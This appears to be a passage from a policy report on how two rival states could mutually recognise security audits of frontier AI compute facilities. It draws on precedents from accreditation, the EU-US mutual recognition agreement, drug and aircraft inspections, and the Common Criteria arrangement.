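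IAF (2025) lists FSSC 22000, a food safety scheme, among the additions for the African regional group. The scheme's rules for certification bodies were added at level 4 and its rules for food companies at level 5. The general standard above them did not have to change. A compute facility scheme could probably be added the same way.

A joint body set up by A and B, or an international standards organisation, could own the scheme. When APAC considers extending its arrangement to a new area, it checks whether an outside owner's demands would threaten the accreditation bodies' independence. A's accreditation body could reasonably object if B owned the scheme alone. B would gain something from joint ownership, because an owner can set extra requirements for accreditation bodies, which APAC's evaluators also check on a sampling basis. For example, A and B could bar assessors who have worked for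 a security service.

APAC asks whether the standard behind a new area is credible and robust, for example because interested parties from many countries agreed on it. A single task force wrote the SL5 draft, which covers the highest security level, and an owner would have to add a method for independent audits.

The scheme needs specialist auditors who can test a containment system, specialist assessors who can tell whether the auditors did it well, and specialist peer evaluators who can judge the assessors. APAC lets its teams bring in technical experts under supervision, but many of the people who know frontier data centres best presumably work, or recently worked, for the companies that run them. This makes it harder to find assessors who are both expert and independent.

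An accreditation body that APAC already recognises for a general standard can easily add a sector under that standard to its scope. It declares that it has introduced the new work and meets the relevant requirements, and an APAC committee reviews the declaration. Evaluators don't fully examine the new work, or watch any of it, until the body's next evaluation, which could be almost four years away.

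This is sensible for food safety but risky between rivals, because A's accreditation body could gain recognition for compute facilities based largely on its own claims, before anyone from another country had watched its assessors work. B should insist on an evaluation first.

If compute facilities needed a new general standard, recognition would take longer. APAC's council, which may meet only once a year, can take several meetings to decide whether to extend the arrangement. A working group then looks for problems, and APAC recruits and trains evaluators. In the past it has also waited until at least four accreditation bodies had passed evaluation in the new area before anyone signed.

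The criteria are likely to take the longest. Even in the easier case of AI management certificates, auditors went about 19 months without specific rules. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the requirements for companies, in December 2023. The rules for auditors, ISO/IEC 42006, followed on 7 July 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). BSI's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) describes these rules as an addition to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for a new certification market. European standards bodies were still consulting on adopting the auditor rules in autumn 2026, according to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026).

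That work covered only how to audit a management process under an existing general standard, and it came after the requirements for companies were finished. The requirements for compute facilities are still in draft, and A and B would have to agree on them while each suspected the other of trying to learn its secrets or slow it down. Once the criteria existed, training assessors would probably take longest, and formal recognition could be quick.

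### What membership does not oblige anyone to do

Under the older accreditation arrangements, signatories have a duty to recognise results from bodies that other signatories have accredited, according to a presentation published by Spain's accreditation body, ENAC. The signatories are accreditation bodies, so State B's accreditation body would have to treat State A's as an equal, but B's regulator could still reject the certificate. European Accreditation's slogan, "Accredited once, accepted everywhere!", is therefore too strong. American regulators, for example, have refused test results from accredited Chinese laboratories.

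The letter to regulators that NATA published is good evidence that accreditation does not bind regulators by itself. In it, the Global Accreditation Cooperation asks governments to write a model clause into their regulations. The clause requires certificates to come from bodies that a signatory has accredited for the relevant standard and scope. It would be unnecessary if accreditation already bound regulators.

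B could adopt the clause as it stands and accept certificates accredited by any signatory with the right scope, including A's. It could also narrow the clause, for instance by requiring accreditation from a third country that both states trust. This would not be unusual, since APAC already expects its members to have a policy on accrediting firms outside their own territory. A would then have to let the third country's assessors examine its certification bodies and, for the witnessed audits, enter its data centres.

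Governments can also make acceptance binding by treaty. Under several of New Zealand's agreements, the country's accreditation body uses accreditation to choose the firms whose results the partner must accept, according to IANZ's *Designated Conformity Assessment Body*.

### What the country scores measure

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a World Internet Conference study led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), assesses 24 countries on 130 yes-or-no questions, answered from public information. It groups the questions into 22 indicators and gives each country a tier on each one, from S (highest) to D (lowest), but no overall score or ranking. On the indicator that covers recognising certificates, fewer than 30 per cent of countries (at most seven) reached tier S or A, which the study counts as "relatively stable" arrangements.

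That indicator combines six questions. One asks whether the national accreditation body has signed an IAF or ILAC arrangement. The others ask whether the country:

- has agreed with another country to cooperate on regulating AI;
- accepts cross-border complaints about AI;
- has joined other countries in investigations or enforcement;
- has issued rulings on foreign AI providers;
- reviews AI services from abroad, or controls their access to its market.

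Only tier S requires a yes to the accreditation question, and it also requires a yes to the other five. A country reaches tier A with joint investigations, rulings on foreign providers, and either a complaints system or a market review, so it could count as having stable arrangements without recognising any foreign certificates. A country whose accreditation body had signed for every available scope could still be placed in tier D if it did none of the other things. The 30 per cent figure therefore mostly measures cross-border enforcement.

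Qiao and colleagues answered the accreditation question from the IAF and ILAC lists of signatories, with a cut-off of 31 August 2026, although both organisations had stopped operating eight months earlier. The answer also does not show which scopes the signature covers, so a country could get a yes through food laboratories alone.

A more relevant question, under a separate indicator on independent verification, is whether the national accreditation body accredits firms to certify AI management systems. A yes would show B's regulator that A has some experience overseeing AI auditors, though not at data centres. But a country can still reach any tier without a yes. None of the 130 questions covers whether a country's regulators accept foreign certificates.

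## How governments agree to accept each other's certificates

Accreditation leaves B's regulator free to refuse A's certificates. B would give up most of that freedom only if it signed a government-to-government recognition agreement with A. The best-documented example is the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) between the European Community, now the EU, and the United States. Officials negotiated it for four years, and other governments soon copied its form. By 2016, according to Correia de Brito and colleagues, only two of its six sector annexes were working. A and B could learn from the agreement's text and from the failure of the other four annexes.

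### The parts of an agreement

The general text sets out procedures that apply to every sector. A separate annex for each sector lists the products, laws and authorities involved, and the annex prevails if the two conflict. Governments can therefore accept each other's certificates for radios without also accepting them for pacemakers.

Suppose A and B signed the same text and added an annex for compute facilities. A government office in A, the designating authority, would choose a certification firm and propose it to B. B would then have 60 days to agree or object. To object, B must have documented evidence that the firm is incompetent or breaks the requirements, and it can ask for 30 more days to verify that evidence. The firm stays off the list in the meantime. A joint committee can order a check on the firm, and A can then propose it again. Each side has one vote on the committee, and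 every decision must be unanimous. The general text has no procedure for listing a firm if B keeps objecting.

B would not have to rely on A's auditors straight away. The 1998 annexes include confidence-building periods so that regulators could judge the other side's work before they depended on it. These periods lasted 18 months for leisure boats, 24 months for telecoms equipment and three years for medicines. During the telecoms period, each side had to evaluate test reports from the other's bodies and answer the applicant within six weeks.

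Once the firm is on the list, A must keep auditing it. B's officials may join those audits only if both governments consent. If B loses confidence in the firm, it sends A its reasons in writing, and the firm can respond. A committee for the sector has 10 days to settle the matter, and the joint committee has another 10. If they can't agree, B can insist on a suspension, which lasts until both sides agree to end it.

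If the two sides deadlock, the side with doubts therefore gets its way. B could exclude one of A's auditors in about three weeks and keep it out indefinitely. But A could do the same to B's auditors, and the agreement provides no neutral judge. A suspension that B considers prudent may look like harassment to A, which could retaliate within the month.

B would normally have to keep accepting the firm's earlier certificates, unless B's regulator rejected them on grounds such as safety. The regulator also keeps an emergency power to ban a dangerous or non-compliant product immediately, but it must give the other side its reasons within 15 days.

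Either side can leave the agreement with six months' notice. Either can also cancel a single annex, but if the two sides then fail to agree on how to keep the other annexes in force, the whole agreement ends. A dispute over data centres could therefore end recognition for radios, which is a good reason for A and B to cover compute facilities in a separate agreement.

### Why telecoms worked and electrical safety failed

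Correia de Brito and colleagues traced what happened to each annex:

| Annex | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | Started on 14 December 2000 and still worked in 2016 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (limits on interference between devices) | Started on 14 December 2000 and still worked in 2016 |
| Leisure boats | Worked from June 2000 until 2006 |
| Electrical safety | Never started |
| Medicine manufacturing | Never fully started in its 1998 form |
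| Medical devices | Lapsed in 2003, after an extended trial period |

Telecoms companies already sold the same equipment around the world and relied increasingly on international standards, so American laboratories had little trouble learning what European regulators required. By June 2001 the United States had designated 23 bodies for telecoms and 43 for electromagnetic compatibility.

This success is weaker evidence for mutual recognition than it looks, because the EU also reduced the need for outside certification. In 1998 it relaxed its telecoms rules so that manufacturers could declare their own equipment compliant, and in 2004 it stopped requiring outside certification for electromagnetic compatibility. American exporters then had much less need for a recognised auditor. B is unlikely to let A's data centres certify themselves in the same way.

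The electrical safety annex failed because the American regulator would not carry it out. The annex required the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator, to rely on European authorities to visit and review test laboratories in Europe. OSHA insisted on making its own visits, and in October 2000 it began asking for a fee. It also rejected applications because they were incomplete or not in English. OSHA had some reason for distrust, because it thought the EU had forwarded applications from 15 member states without much review. But a functioning committee could have dealt with these problems in the applications.

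The United States also had little to gain. American manufacturers could already declare their own electrical goods safe for the European market, while European manufacturers needed certification under OSHA's system. American industry opposed the electrical safety annex because that system gave it some protection from foreign competitors. The negotiators had tried to link the sectors by delaying the telecoms annex until a representative number of electrical safety bodies had been accepted, but the telecoms annex started anyway.

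A and B could easily repeat this. If A has many large training sites and B has few, A's companies gain most from recognition, while B's regulator has to accept more certificates on trust than A's does. B's diplomats might still sign as part of a wider bargain, and B's regulator might then obstruct the agreement. The European Commission concluded in 2004 that a political agreement can't guarantee results when an independent agency has to implement it.

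Another reason the boats annex fell out of use is that it covered safety but not the noise and emissions rules the EU later added. This matters for AI because B's AI rules would probably change far more often than rules for boats.

After these experiences, the Commission decided against new agreements between countries whose rules differ widely. It preferred cases like marine equipment, where the EU and the United States reached a separate agreement in 2004 covering some 49 types of product. That agreement was relatively easy to conclude because both sides already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organization. Recognition does not legally require common rules, but it has worked best where the rules were already similar. A and B would benefit from agreeing on a technical standard for halting a training run before they negotiate who may test compliance with it.

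### How drug inspectors came to rely on each other

Drug inspections are the closest match to facility audits. An inspector visits a factory, checks whether it follows good manufacturing practice, and writes a report that a foreign regulator may use instead of making its own visit. But these inspectors work for governments, so each side had to assess the other's public inspectorates instead of private firms.

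The 1998 annex gave the two sides three years to decide whether their inspection systems were equivalent. They had not agreed on a definition of good manufacturing practice, so the annex included both definitions and a promise to revisit them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) felt it had to examine the laws and practices of every member state, and it also wanted joint training and inspections. An FDA official complained that the agency had not received enough resources for this. The two sides never finished the confidence-building work.

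Trade secrets in inspection reports were one obstacle until 2012, when Congress allowed the FDA to share certain secrets with a foreign government without first asking the company, provided that the government could protect them and agreed in writing to do so. In September 2014 the EU invited the FDA to watch its internal audits of national inspectorates.

FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) describes how the FDA assessed each country's drug inspectorate. FDA staff observed an audit of the inspectorate, which included watching its inspectors at work in a drug factory. The auditors used 78 indicators, based on those of an international network of more than 50 drug regulators. The FDA then made its own assessment, using documents such as the inspectorate's conflict-of-interest rules, sample reports, training records and list of factories. It checked whether the inspectorate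 had legal powers, enough money, trained staff and the means to act against a bad factory, but did not require procedures identical to its own.

The EU restarted its reciprocal assessment of the FDA in 2014, and Britain's medicines regulator led the team from 2015, according to the trade article *MRA*. In June 2017 the EU confirmed that the FDA's inspections were equivalent to its own. A rewritten annex took effect on 1 November 2017. By then, the FDA had recognised the inspectorates of eight of the 28 member states.

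The rest followed in batches, which the European Medicines Agency lists in its *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). Germany followed on 26 June 2019. Slovakia came last, on 11 July, four days before a deadline after which the agreement could have ended, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. Veterinary medicines needed another round of assessments, which ran until 29 May 2026.

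The FDA needed five years to assess all 28 member states, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*. For the other 16 of the 21 years, the two sides had no workable method. A and B might therefore need less than two decades if they decided early how to share secrets and who would pay for the assessments. But the EU and the United States are allies, and A would have to let B's officials watch an audit inside a data centre. The peer evaluators who check accreditation bodies for certification don't do this.

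Each side still reserves the right to inspect a factory in the other's territory at any time. Each also makes its own enforcement decisions, so the FDA can accept the facts in a European report without taking the same action. The arrangement currently excludes vaccines and products made from human plasma. The FDA doesn't use routine inspections by foreign regulators to replace its own inspections for approving a particular drug, but it does use them to judge whether it needs to make one.

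A regulator may keep inspecting factories itself even after years of checking its partners, and the FDA's savings from recognition look modest so far. The FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* counts 61 inspections by partners under all its recognition agreements in the year to September 2025, and 1,248 by the FDA itself, 546 of them abroad. Partners therefore did under 5 per cent of the total. RAPS reported 198 partner inspections the year before. The industry article *More FDA Inspections again* cites a survey of 26 drug companies and two trade associations, which found that FDA inspections in the EU rose in 2023 and that the EU agreement would have covered about three-quarters of them.

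Since October 2025, an extension has allowed EU authorities to rely, case by case, on FDA inspections in other countries. A state that distrusts its rival's inspectors could similarly rely on a friendly state's inspection of a data centre in the rival's territory, if the rival let the friendly state in.

### Aircraft approvals between the United States and China

The United States and China, though rivals, already accepted each other's airworthiness certification under an older agreement, although China set special requirements for imports, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA 2010). They signed a new aviation safety agreement in 2005 but didn't agree on detailed procedures for using it until October 2017, according to the aviation news service AIN (2017).

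The FAA's *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (2017) cover design approval, production surveillance, export approval, and what happens after a design is approved. They let each regulator draw on the other's work, but they don't make an American approval automatically valid in China. An American manufacturer that wants to sell a new aircraft type there sends the FAA its data and an application for a Chinese type certificate. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) then decides how much to examine before issuing its own certificate. Chinese manufacturers seeking American certificates go through the same process, called validation.

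FAA's *Obtaining Certification Approval from China* describes three kinds of list that guide these decisions: subjects that need special emphasis, significant differences between the two countries' standards, and "areas for further technical confidence building". The last kind is the most useful for A and B because it is in effect an official list of the subjects on which one regulator does not yet fully trust the other. According to FAA's *Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building*, the FAA uses its list to help choose the validation route for a Chinese product and, on the limited technical route, to help decide how widely and deeply to review the product itself.

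B could use the same approach. Its regulator might accept A's findings on door locks and staff access, examine the halt test more closely, and do all the checks for tampered chips itself. If A's auditors did well, B could shorten its list of extra checks without renegotiating the treaty.

The talks also show that rivals expect something in return. China had developed its own industry for replacement aircraft parts and asked the United States to begin accepting parts made under Chinese approval, according to AVM Magazine, which covers aircraft maintenance.

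Mutual recognition is easier for aircraft than for data centres. The importing state can physically examine an imported aircraft, and a crash is hard to hide. Both governments also want their passengers to survive. But state A might never learn that someone had copied a model from its data centre, and if it did, it might not tell state B. The aviation procedures also don't show how often either regulator has accepted the other's findings without checking them.

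### What recognition saves

Most research on recognition agreements measures their effect on trade. Correia de Brito and colleagues summarise a survey of the studies published up to mid-2009. Of the nine studies that relied on interviews, questionnaires or case studies, six found a clear increase in trade and three found little or none. Two of the three statistical studies also found an increase. The third found no effect from the agreement between the EU and Australia, but it covered only the first two or three years.

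Later statistical work supports a modest benefit. Orefice, Piermartini and Rocha (2012) used a database of regional trade agreements and found about 7 per cent more trade where an agreement included commitments on technical barriers. Recognising each other's tests and certificates raised trade more than harmonising the testing procedures, but for the product rules themselves, harmonising raised trade more than recognition. Chen and Mattoo (2008) found that when recognition applied only to goods originating in the member countries, exports from excluded countries tended to fall.

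Recognition can't save much more than the cost of the repeated test. One set of estimates, based on trade data and surveys of businesses and experts, put the cost of non-tariff barriers at 21.5 per cent for American goods exports to the EU and 25.4 per cent in the other direction. Correia de Brito and colleagues reckon that repeated testing and certification account for only a few percentage points of this, and that differences between the rules account for most of the rest. In telecoms, the estimated costs were still around 20 per cent even though the annex worked well. These figures exclude the sales a company loses while it waits for approval, which can be substantial.

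Governments also pay to run the agreements. Japan found this expensive enough to try an alternative for some products, approving particular foreign bodies itself without asking for anything in return, but it had approved only seven.

The company in State A would probably save the cost of a second audit and some waiting time. State B is concerned with security, and the trade studies provide no evidence on that. Correia de Brito and colleagues found that existing agreements have little or nothing to do with managing global risks.

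### What the EU's AI Act allows

Under the EU's AI Act, some high-risk AI systems need an assessment by a notified body, which is an assessor that an EU government has approved. Article 39 allows bodies from a non-EU country to do this work if the EU has an agreement with that country and the bodies meet the Act's requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Recital 127 describes this as consistent with the EU's commitments under world trade rules.

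No mutual recognition agreement appears to be in force for the EU's AI Act as of December 2026. The EU's 1998 agreement with the United States would not apply automatically because its annexes name particular products and laws, so the two sides would have to add an annex for AI.

Even a new annex under Article 39 would not cover A's data centre, because notified bodies assess AI systems, such as software that identifies people in a crowd by their faces. They check these systems against rules on matters like data quality and human oversight. The Act's closest rule on facilities, Article 55, requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure. The Commission enforces that rule, and notified bodies have no role under the Act in certifying the building.

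### A compute facility annex for State A and State B

A and B could draft an annex from parts of these agreements, changing them where secrecy or distrust requires it. The clauses below are a sketch, and any time limits not taken from an existing agreement are illustrative.

1. The annex covers sites above an agreed number of chips, and only claims that an auditor can test, such as the ten-minute halt and the limit on outgoing data. Military halls are exempt, but each certificate must list every hall that the auditor did not enter.
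2. Auditors in A apply B's rules, and auditors in B apply A's. When either state adds a rule, existing certificates remain valid for the old ones while the joint committee works out how to audit the new one. Otherwise the annex could go the way of the one for boats.
3. Each government proposes certification bodies, and the other has 60 days to object. The 1998 text requires evidence, which B may be unwilling to show if it came from spies. Each side could therefore have three objections a year for which it gives no reasons.
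4. For the first two years nobody has to accept a certificate. B's observers watch A's auditors at work, starting at a site that A considers less sensitive, and score them against published indicators. If B still distrusts a firm, it accepts that firm's audits only when a body from a third country takes part. The 1998 drug annex had a similar fallback, under which the FDA would accept inspections that an unrecognised authority carried out jointly with a recognised one.
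5. Each regulator publishes a list of the subjects it will go on checking itself, as the aviation regulators do. The committee reviews the lists every year.
6. Both states pass laws to protect each other's secrets. B's regulator reads the full audit report in a secure room in A and takes home only the agreed findings.
7. If B doubts a report, it asks for clarification and then for a new audit. If it still isn't satisfied, it can have the site inspected. The drug annex allows the importing side to make that last visit itself, but A would probably accept only inspectors from a third country.
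8. The joint committee has 20 days to settle a complaint about an auditor before the complaining side can insist on a suspension. To discourage retaliation, that side must then show its reasons to an expert from a third country. The suspended auditor's existing certificates expire after 90 days, because evidence about software and staff soon goes out of date.
9. B's regulator can reject any certificate immediately in an emergency, but must explain why within 15 days. Either state can leave the agreement with six months' notice.

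## What happened when states tried to share security certificates

Governments have accepted each other's security certificates since the late 1990s, mainly under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), which covers IT products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. No other working arrangement is as close in subject to what A and B need. Governments accept these certificates even though a laboratory that tests a firewall's security may learn how to break into every network the firewall protects. A rival's spies would value that knowledge far more than the trade secrets a drug inspector may learn.

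### How the Common Criteria arrangement works

The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) are an international standard for describing and testing a product's security. The manufacturer lists the security functions it claims the product has and pays a laboratory to test them. A national certification body supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate. If a manufacturer never claimed that its firewall resists a certain attack, the certificate is no evidence of whether the firewall does.

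The standard defines seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7, which indicate how thoroughly the laboratory examines a product. At EAL2, the laboratory tests the product and studies its basic design. *The Price to Pay*, a post from the evaluation company atsec, quotes the standard's description of EAL2: "a low to moderate level of independently assured security" (atsec 2012). At EAL4, the laboratory also reads at least part of the source code.

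Common Criteria Portal's *Members of the CCRA* listed 36 states in September 2026, and half of them issue no certificates:

| Role | Members |
|---|---|
| Issue certificates and accept them | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Malaysia, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Turkey, United States |
| Only accept them | Austria, Bangladesh, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Ethiopia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Indonesia, Israel, Jordan, New Zealand, Pakistan, Slovakia, Ukraine, United Kingdom |

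The number may have risen since, because ICCC's *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony* was on the programme for 29 September.

Several of the bodies that issue certificates under the CCRA belong to defence ministries or intelligence services. The American one is at Fort Meade, home of the National Security Agency, and Spain's is part of the national intelligence centre. B's regulator worries that A's security services might pressure a private auditor. CCRA members accept certificates even when the security services are the certifier, presumably because most of the members are on good terms.

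Experts from other issuing members follow a country's certification body through real evaluations before its certificates are recognized abroad, and again about every five years. This is closer scrutiny than APAC's evaluators give certification, because they stay in the certification body's office. atsec (2013) still thought the oversight too weak, arguing that the arrangement had never specified how competent laboratories and certifiers must be and lacked detailed procedures for making their results comparable.

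A member can refuse a certificate if accepting it would break the member's own law, particularly if the product will protect classified information. A European agreement, SOG-IS's *Accord SOG IS de 1999* (1999), has a similar clause that limits the refusal to "that application only". A defence ministry could therefore reject a certified firewall for its secret network, but the country's tax office would still be expected to recognise the same certificate.

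That expectation is political, because the CCRA's members agreed in its text that it is not legally binding and that they will not take each other to court over it. Onmanorama's *India assumes chair of Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB)* (2026) nevertheless calls it a treaty.

### Why the ceiling came down in 2014

Under the original arrangement, members recognised certificates for any kind of product up to EAL4. NIAP, the American certifier, told buyers that it accepted foreign certificates only up to that level.

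On 8 September 2014 the 26 members at the time ratified a new text. Members still recognise EAL1 and EAL2 certificates for any product. Above EAL2, they recognise a certificate only if the laboratory worked from a collaborative protection profile, an agreed set of requirements and tests for one type of product, such as disk encryption. A profile can go up to EAL4. According to Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products*, a certificate at EAL3 or higher without such a profile now counts abroad as EAL2.

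This can be expensive. If a government needs EAL4 for a product with no agreed profile, it may have to order a new evaluation, even if a laboratory abroad has already done the same work. In *The Price to Pay*, atsec warned that one product might go through several evaluations to meet identical requirements in different countries.

The members' official reasons, given in the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*, were to raise the general security of certified products without raising prices or delaying sales, and to make results comparable and reproducible. Sweden's Dag Ströman, who chaired the management committee, added that manufacturers had to certify products several times against similar but different national rules.

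In atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), Gerald Krummeck, who ran the company's German laboratory, inferred that some nations no longer trusted others' certificates at the higher levels because the committee had failed to hold everyone to a common standard. He doubted that a checklist would solve the problem, because products differ too much and a good evaluator, like a good doctor, has to notice things that are not on the list. A commenter replied that the old evaluations took so long that some products were off the market by the time their evaluations finished.

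Krummeck was guessing at other governments' motives, and atsec made its money from evaluations. But the two explanations can both be true. If laboratories in two countries get different results from the same product, a government has good reason to stop relying on the other country's laboratory, whether or not it says so publicly.

The Common Criteria Portal's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) records that two nations objected to lowering the limit to EAL2. The 2012 plan also capped the agreed profiles at EAL2, so the final text was less restrictive.

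The new collaborative protection profiles took time to write. In August 2013, atsec counted 119 protection profiles on the arrangement's website, none of them collaborative. The first collaborative profiles appeared in February 2015. For database software, a working group released its outline requirements for comment in October 2016, and the finished profile followed in June 2020.

### Whether recognition narrows as the stakes rise

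Under the clause on classified information, a certified product loses its recognition when it moves to a secret network, even though neither the product nor its certificate has changed. The clause fits the view that states share certificates only when little depends on them, but the history as a whole does not prove it.

The 2014 ceiling is weaker evidence because an assurance level measures how thoroughly the laboratory examined a product, not how much damage a failure would do. sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a database of certificates, includes Juniper software for network switches that the United States certified in June 2026 at EAL1, the lowest level. Large organisations run their networks on such equipment. If the stakes had driven the change, an agreed profile would not have been enough to restore recognition up to EAL4. After the change, members accepted deep evaluations only where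 they had agreed on the tests in advance.

Under the SOG-IS agreement, European governments recognised each other's smart-card certificates well above EAL4, even though bank cards and passports matter a great deal. They could do so because a small number of specialist laboratories had worked out common ways of rating attacks. But according to BSI, Germany's cybersecurity office, only the German, French, British and Dutch certification bodies qualified at first.

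The EU has since built its own scheme, the EUCC, on that agreement. ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme* describes it as voluntary for manufacturers. A certificate issued in one member state counts in all of them, this time by law. According to atsec's *One year of EUCC*, the old national schemes in the EU may no longer issue new certificates since March 2026, and atsec's own private certification body can now issue EUCC certificates at the level the EU calls "high". The French passport software in the sec-certs database holds EUCC certificates at EAL4 and EAL5 with extra requirements.

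States limit recognition when a failure would expose their secrets and when they cannot reproduce the other side's result. A and B can reduce the second problem by agreeing on tests. The EU went further than the CCRA on the first, but its members share a legislature and a court.

### Rivals inside the arrangement and outside it

Some members of the CCRA are on bad terms with each other. India and Pakistan both belong. Turkey belongs alongside Cyprus, whose government it does not recognise, and Malaysia belongs alongside Israel, which it does not recognise. India has chaired the arrangement's technical board since April 2026.

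In each of these pairs, one state issues certificates and the other only accepts them, so the arrangement has never required these rivals to recognise each other's certificates. This makes it a less encouraging precedent for A and B than it first appears. Pakistan is expected to recognise India's certificates, but India never has to decide whether to trust a Pakistani one, because there are none. Pakistan's membership also does not show that its ministries rely on Indian certificates when they buy products.

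China and Russia are not members of the CCRA. China tests IT products against GB/T 18336, a national standard that adopts ISO/IEC 15408, which CCRA members also use, so different criteria are not the obstacle. Under China's Cybersecurity Law, certain network equipment and security products must be tested or certified by approved Chinese bodies before they can be sold. Since 2021, Chinese rules have also required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the government within two days of learning about them. A foreign manufacturer might reasonably worry about who else would see a Chinese laboratory's findings, and China could have the same concern about the US certifier at Fort Meade, which the National Security Agency runs.

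Chinese companies can still get certificates from member states, and Spain has certified Huawei equipment, but several European governments have restricted Huawei anyway. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* recommends buying certified products but warns that a certification is neither an endorsement nor a warranty. A laboratory can establish that a product does what its maker claims, but it cannot test for what the maker's government might later order the maker to do.

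### The dispute over European cloud certificates

That problem has held up the EU's cloud certificate for years. A cloud service resembles a compute facility more than a firewall does, because it consists of buildings, staff and constantly changing software, and its owner answers to a government.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a first draft of the scheme in December 2020. American companies provide most of Europe's cloud services. US authorities can order these companies under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, to hand over data they control, even if it is stored in a Frankfurt data centre that passes every technical test.

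France wanted the highest level of the certificate to require immunity from foreign law. For the same purpose, its national label for cloud services, SecNumCloud, has since 2022 required providers to have their headquarters in the EU. No single non-European shareholder may hold more than 24 per cent of the company, and non-European shareholders together may hold no more than 39 per cent. An auditor can easily check these figures, but they are only a rough guide to whom the company would obey.

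Drafts of the EU scheme included similar requirements. The Netherlands and several other member states objected, partly because the rules would shut out suppliers their own companies depended on. In March 2024, a new draft replaced the requirement for immunity from foreign law with a requirement that providers disclose where they keep data and which foreign laws apply to them. European companies, including Airbus, Orange and Deutsche Telekom, protested that this left sensitive data exposed.

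The scheme was still a draft in January 2026 and appears to remain one. That month, the European Commission proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act, the law under which the EU creates such certificates. The revision would address distrust of foreign governments more directly, through a power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks.

EU member states have abandoned the proposed power to designate countries as cyber security risks, according to *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks* (Kitson, 2026). Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) adds that Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would still face restrictions in critical infrastructure. These are press reports of the member states' position, and the European Parliament must also agree to the final law.

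A and B would have a harder version of this dispute. A European customer who fears American law can choose a European provider, but B cannot avoid A's law at a site in A. A's government can give orders to anyone on its territory, so no ownership rule would make the site immune from them.

Under the more modest proposal in the 2024 draft, the certificate could list the legal powers that A holds over the operator, such as a power to demand a copy of the weights or to forbid a halt. B's regulator could then decide which purposes those powers matter for. But A may also have secret powers, and the auditor would break A's law by listing them.

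### What a compute facility scheme could copy

A and B could borrow the idea of tiers. The bottom tier would cover measurements that any two competent auditors should agree on, such as the number of chips, the speed of the outgoing line and the time it takes to halt a run. B would accept these from any listed auditor in A. The next tier would cover claims for which both states had written a joint profile with test instructions, for example on how to establish who can copy the weights. B would treat open-ended work, such as the trial break-ins needed for the upper RAND security levels, as useful but not binding, however thorough the auditor.

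The first profiles should be simple. States that wanted to cooperate took most of four years to agree on how to test a database, so by the time states agree on a profile for containing AI agents, the agents it was written for will probably be out of date.

B could also copy the narrow refusal. It might accept a certificate when a company in A sells a model to B's retailers, and refuse the same certificate when B's army is the customer. The auditor would stay on the list, and A would have less reason to retaliate.

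States could also join in steps. Singapore left the CCRA in 2015 because it lacked the resources for the work, rejoined in 2016 as a state that only accepts certificates, and began issuing them in 2019. According to ICTIP, the Ukrainian institute involved, Ukraine now wants to move from accepting certificates to issuing them, and one condition is that it takes part in the governing bodies. Countries with few AI chips could join a similar scheme for AI facilities without first training auditors.

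The members' checks on each other would be harder to apply to data centres. A laboratory in B can buy the firewall that A tested and repeat the test at home, because every copy runs the same software, but it cannot do this with A's data centre. Experts who observed an audit there would also see the weaknesses of a site in use, whereas a firewall's maker can often repair a flaw before the product reaches customers.

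A and B would also need certifiers outside their intelligence services, since neither would accept a certificate from the other's. Their certificates would have to expire much sooner than the CCRA's, which normally stay on the list for five years, although the one for the Juniper software runs for two. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019, after its cybersecurity agency concluded that evaluating individual products was becoming less important than good system design, awareness of threats and a quick response to them. Those are mostly things that a data centre's operator does every day, and the CCRA has no method for certifying them.

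## Whether a foreign auditor's report can be believed

Suppose states A and B have signed an agreement, written joint tests and listed a certification body in A. B's regulator then receives a report that the operator halted a training run in eight minutes, but nobody from B was there. The auditor may have had a reason to lie, may have lacked the skill to notice a trick, or may never have entered the hall where the sensitive work happens. The regulator has to assess incentives, competence and access separately because better pay, for example, won't help an auditor who isn't allowed into the hall.

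### How much a certificate is worth

How confident B can be in a certificate depends partly on how often auditors pass sites that break its rules. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 sites comply with B's rules and 200 don't. Auditors pass 95 per cent of the compliant sites, which makes 760 deserved certificates. If they also pass 10 per cent of the non-compliant sites, they issue 20 undeserved certificates, and B can be 97 per cent confident that a certified site complies (760 out of 780). If they pass 60 per cent, they issue 120 undeserved certificates, and B's confidence falls to 86 per cent (760 out of 880).

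B would have been right 80 per cent of the time by assuming that every site complied, so the lax auditors have added only six percentage points. If B accepts 20 of their certificates, it should expect nearly three non-compliant sites among them, compared with an average of half a site among 20 from the stricter auditors.

B will probably start with a lower opinion of its rival's data centres, and then the auditors matter even more:

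| Share of sites that comply | B's confidence if auditors pass 10% of bad sites | B's confidence if auditors pass 60% of bad sites |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 86% |
| 50% | 90% | 61% |
| 20% | 70% | 28% |

B should be most afraid of A's security services putting pressure on an auditor over a single site. These averages could stay excellent even if the certificate for that site were no evidence of its safety.

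### Who picks and pays the auditor

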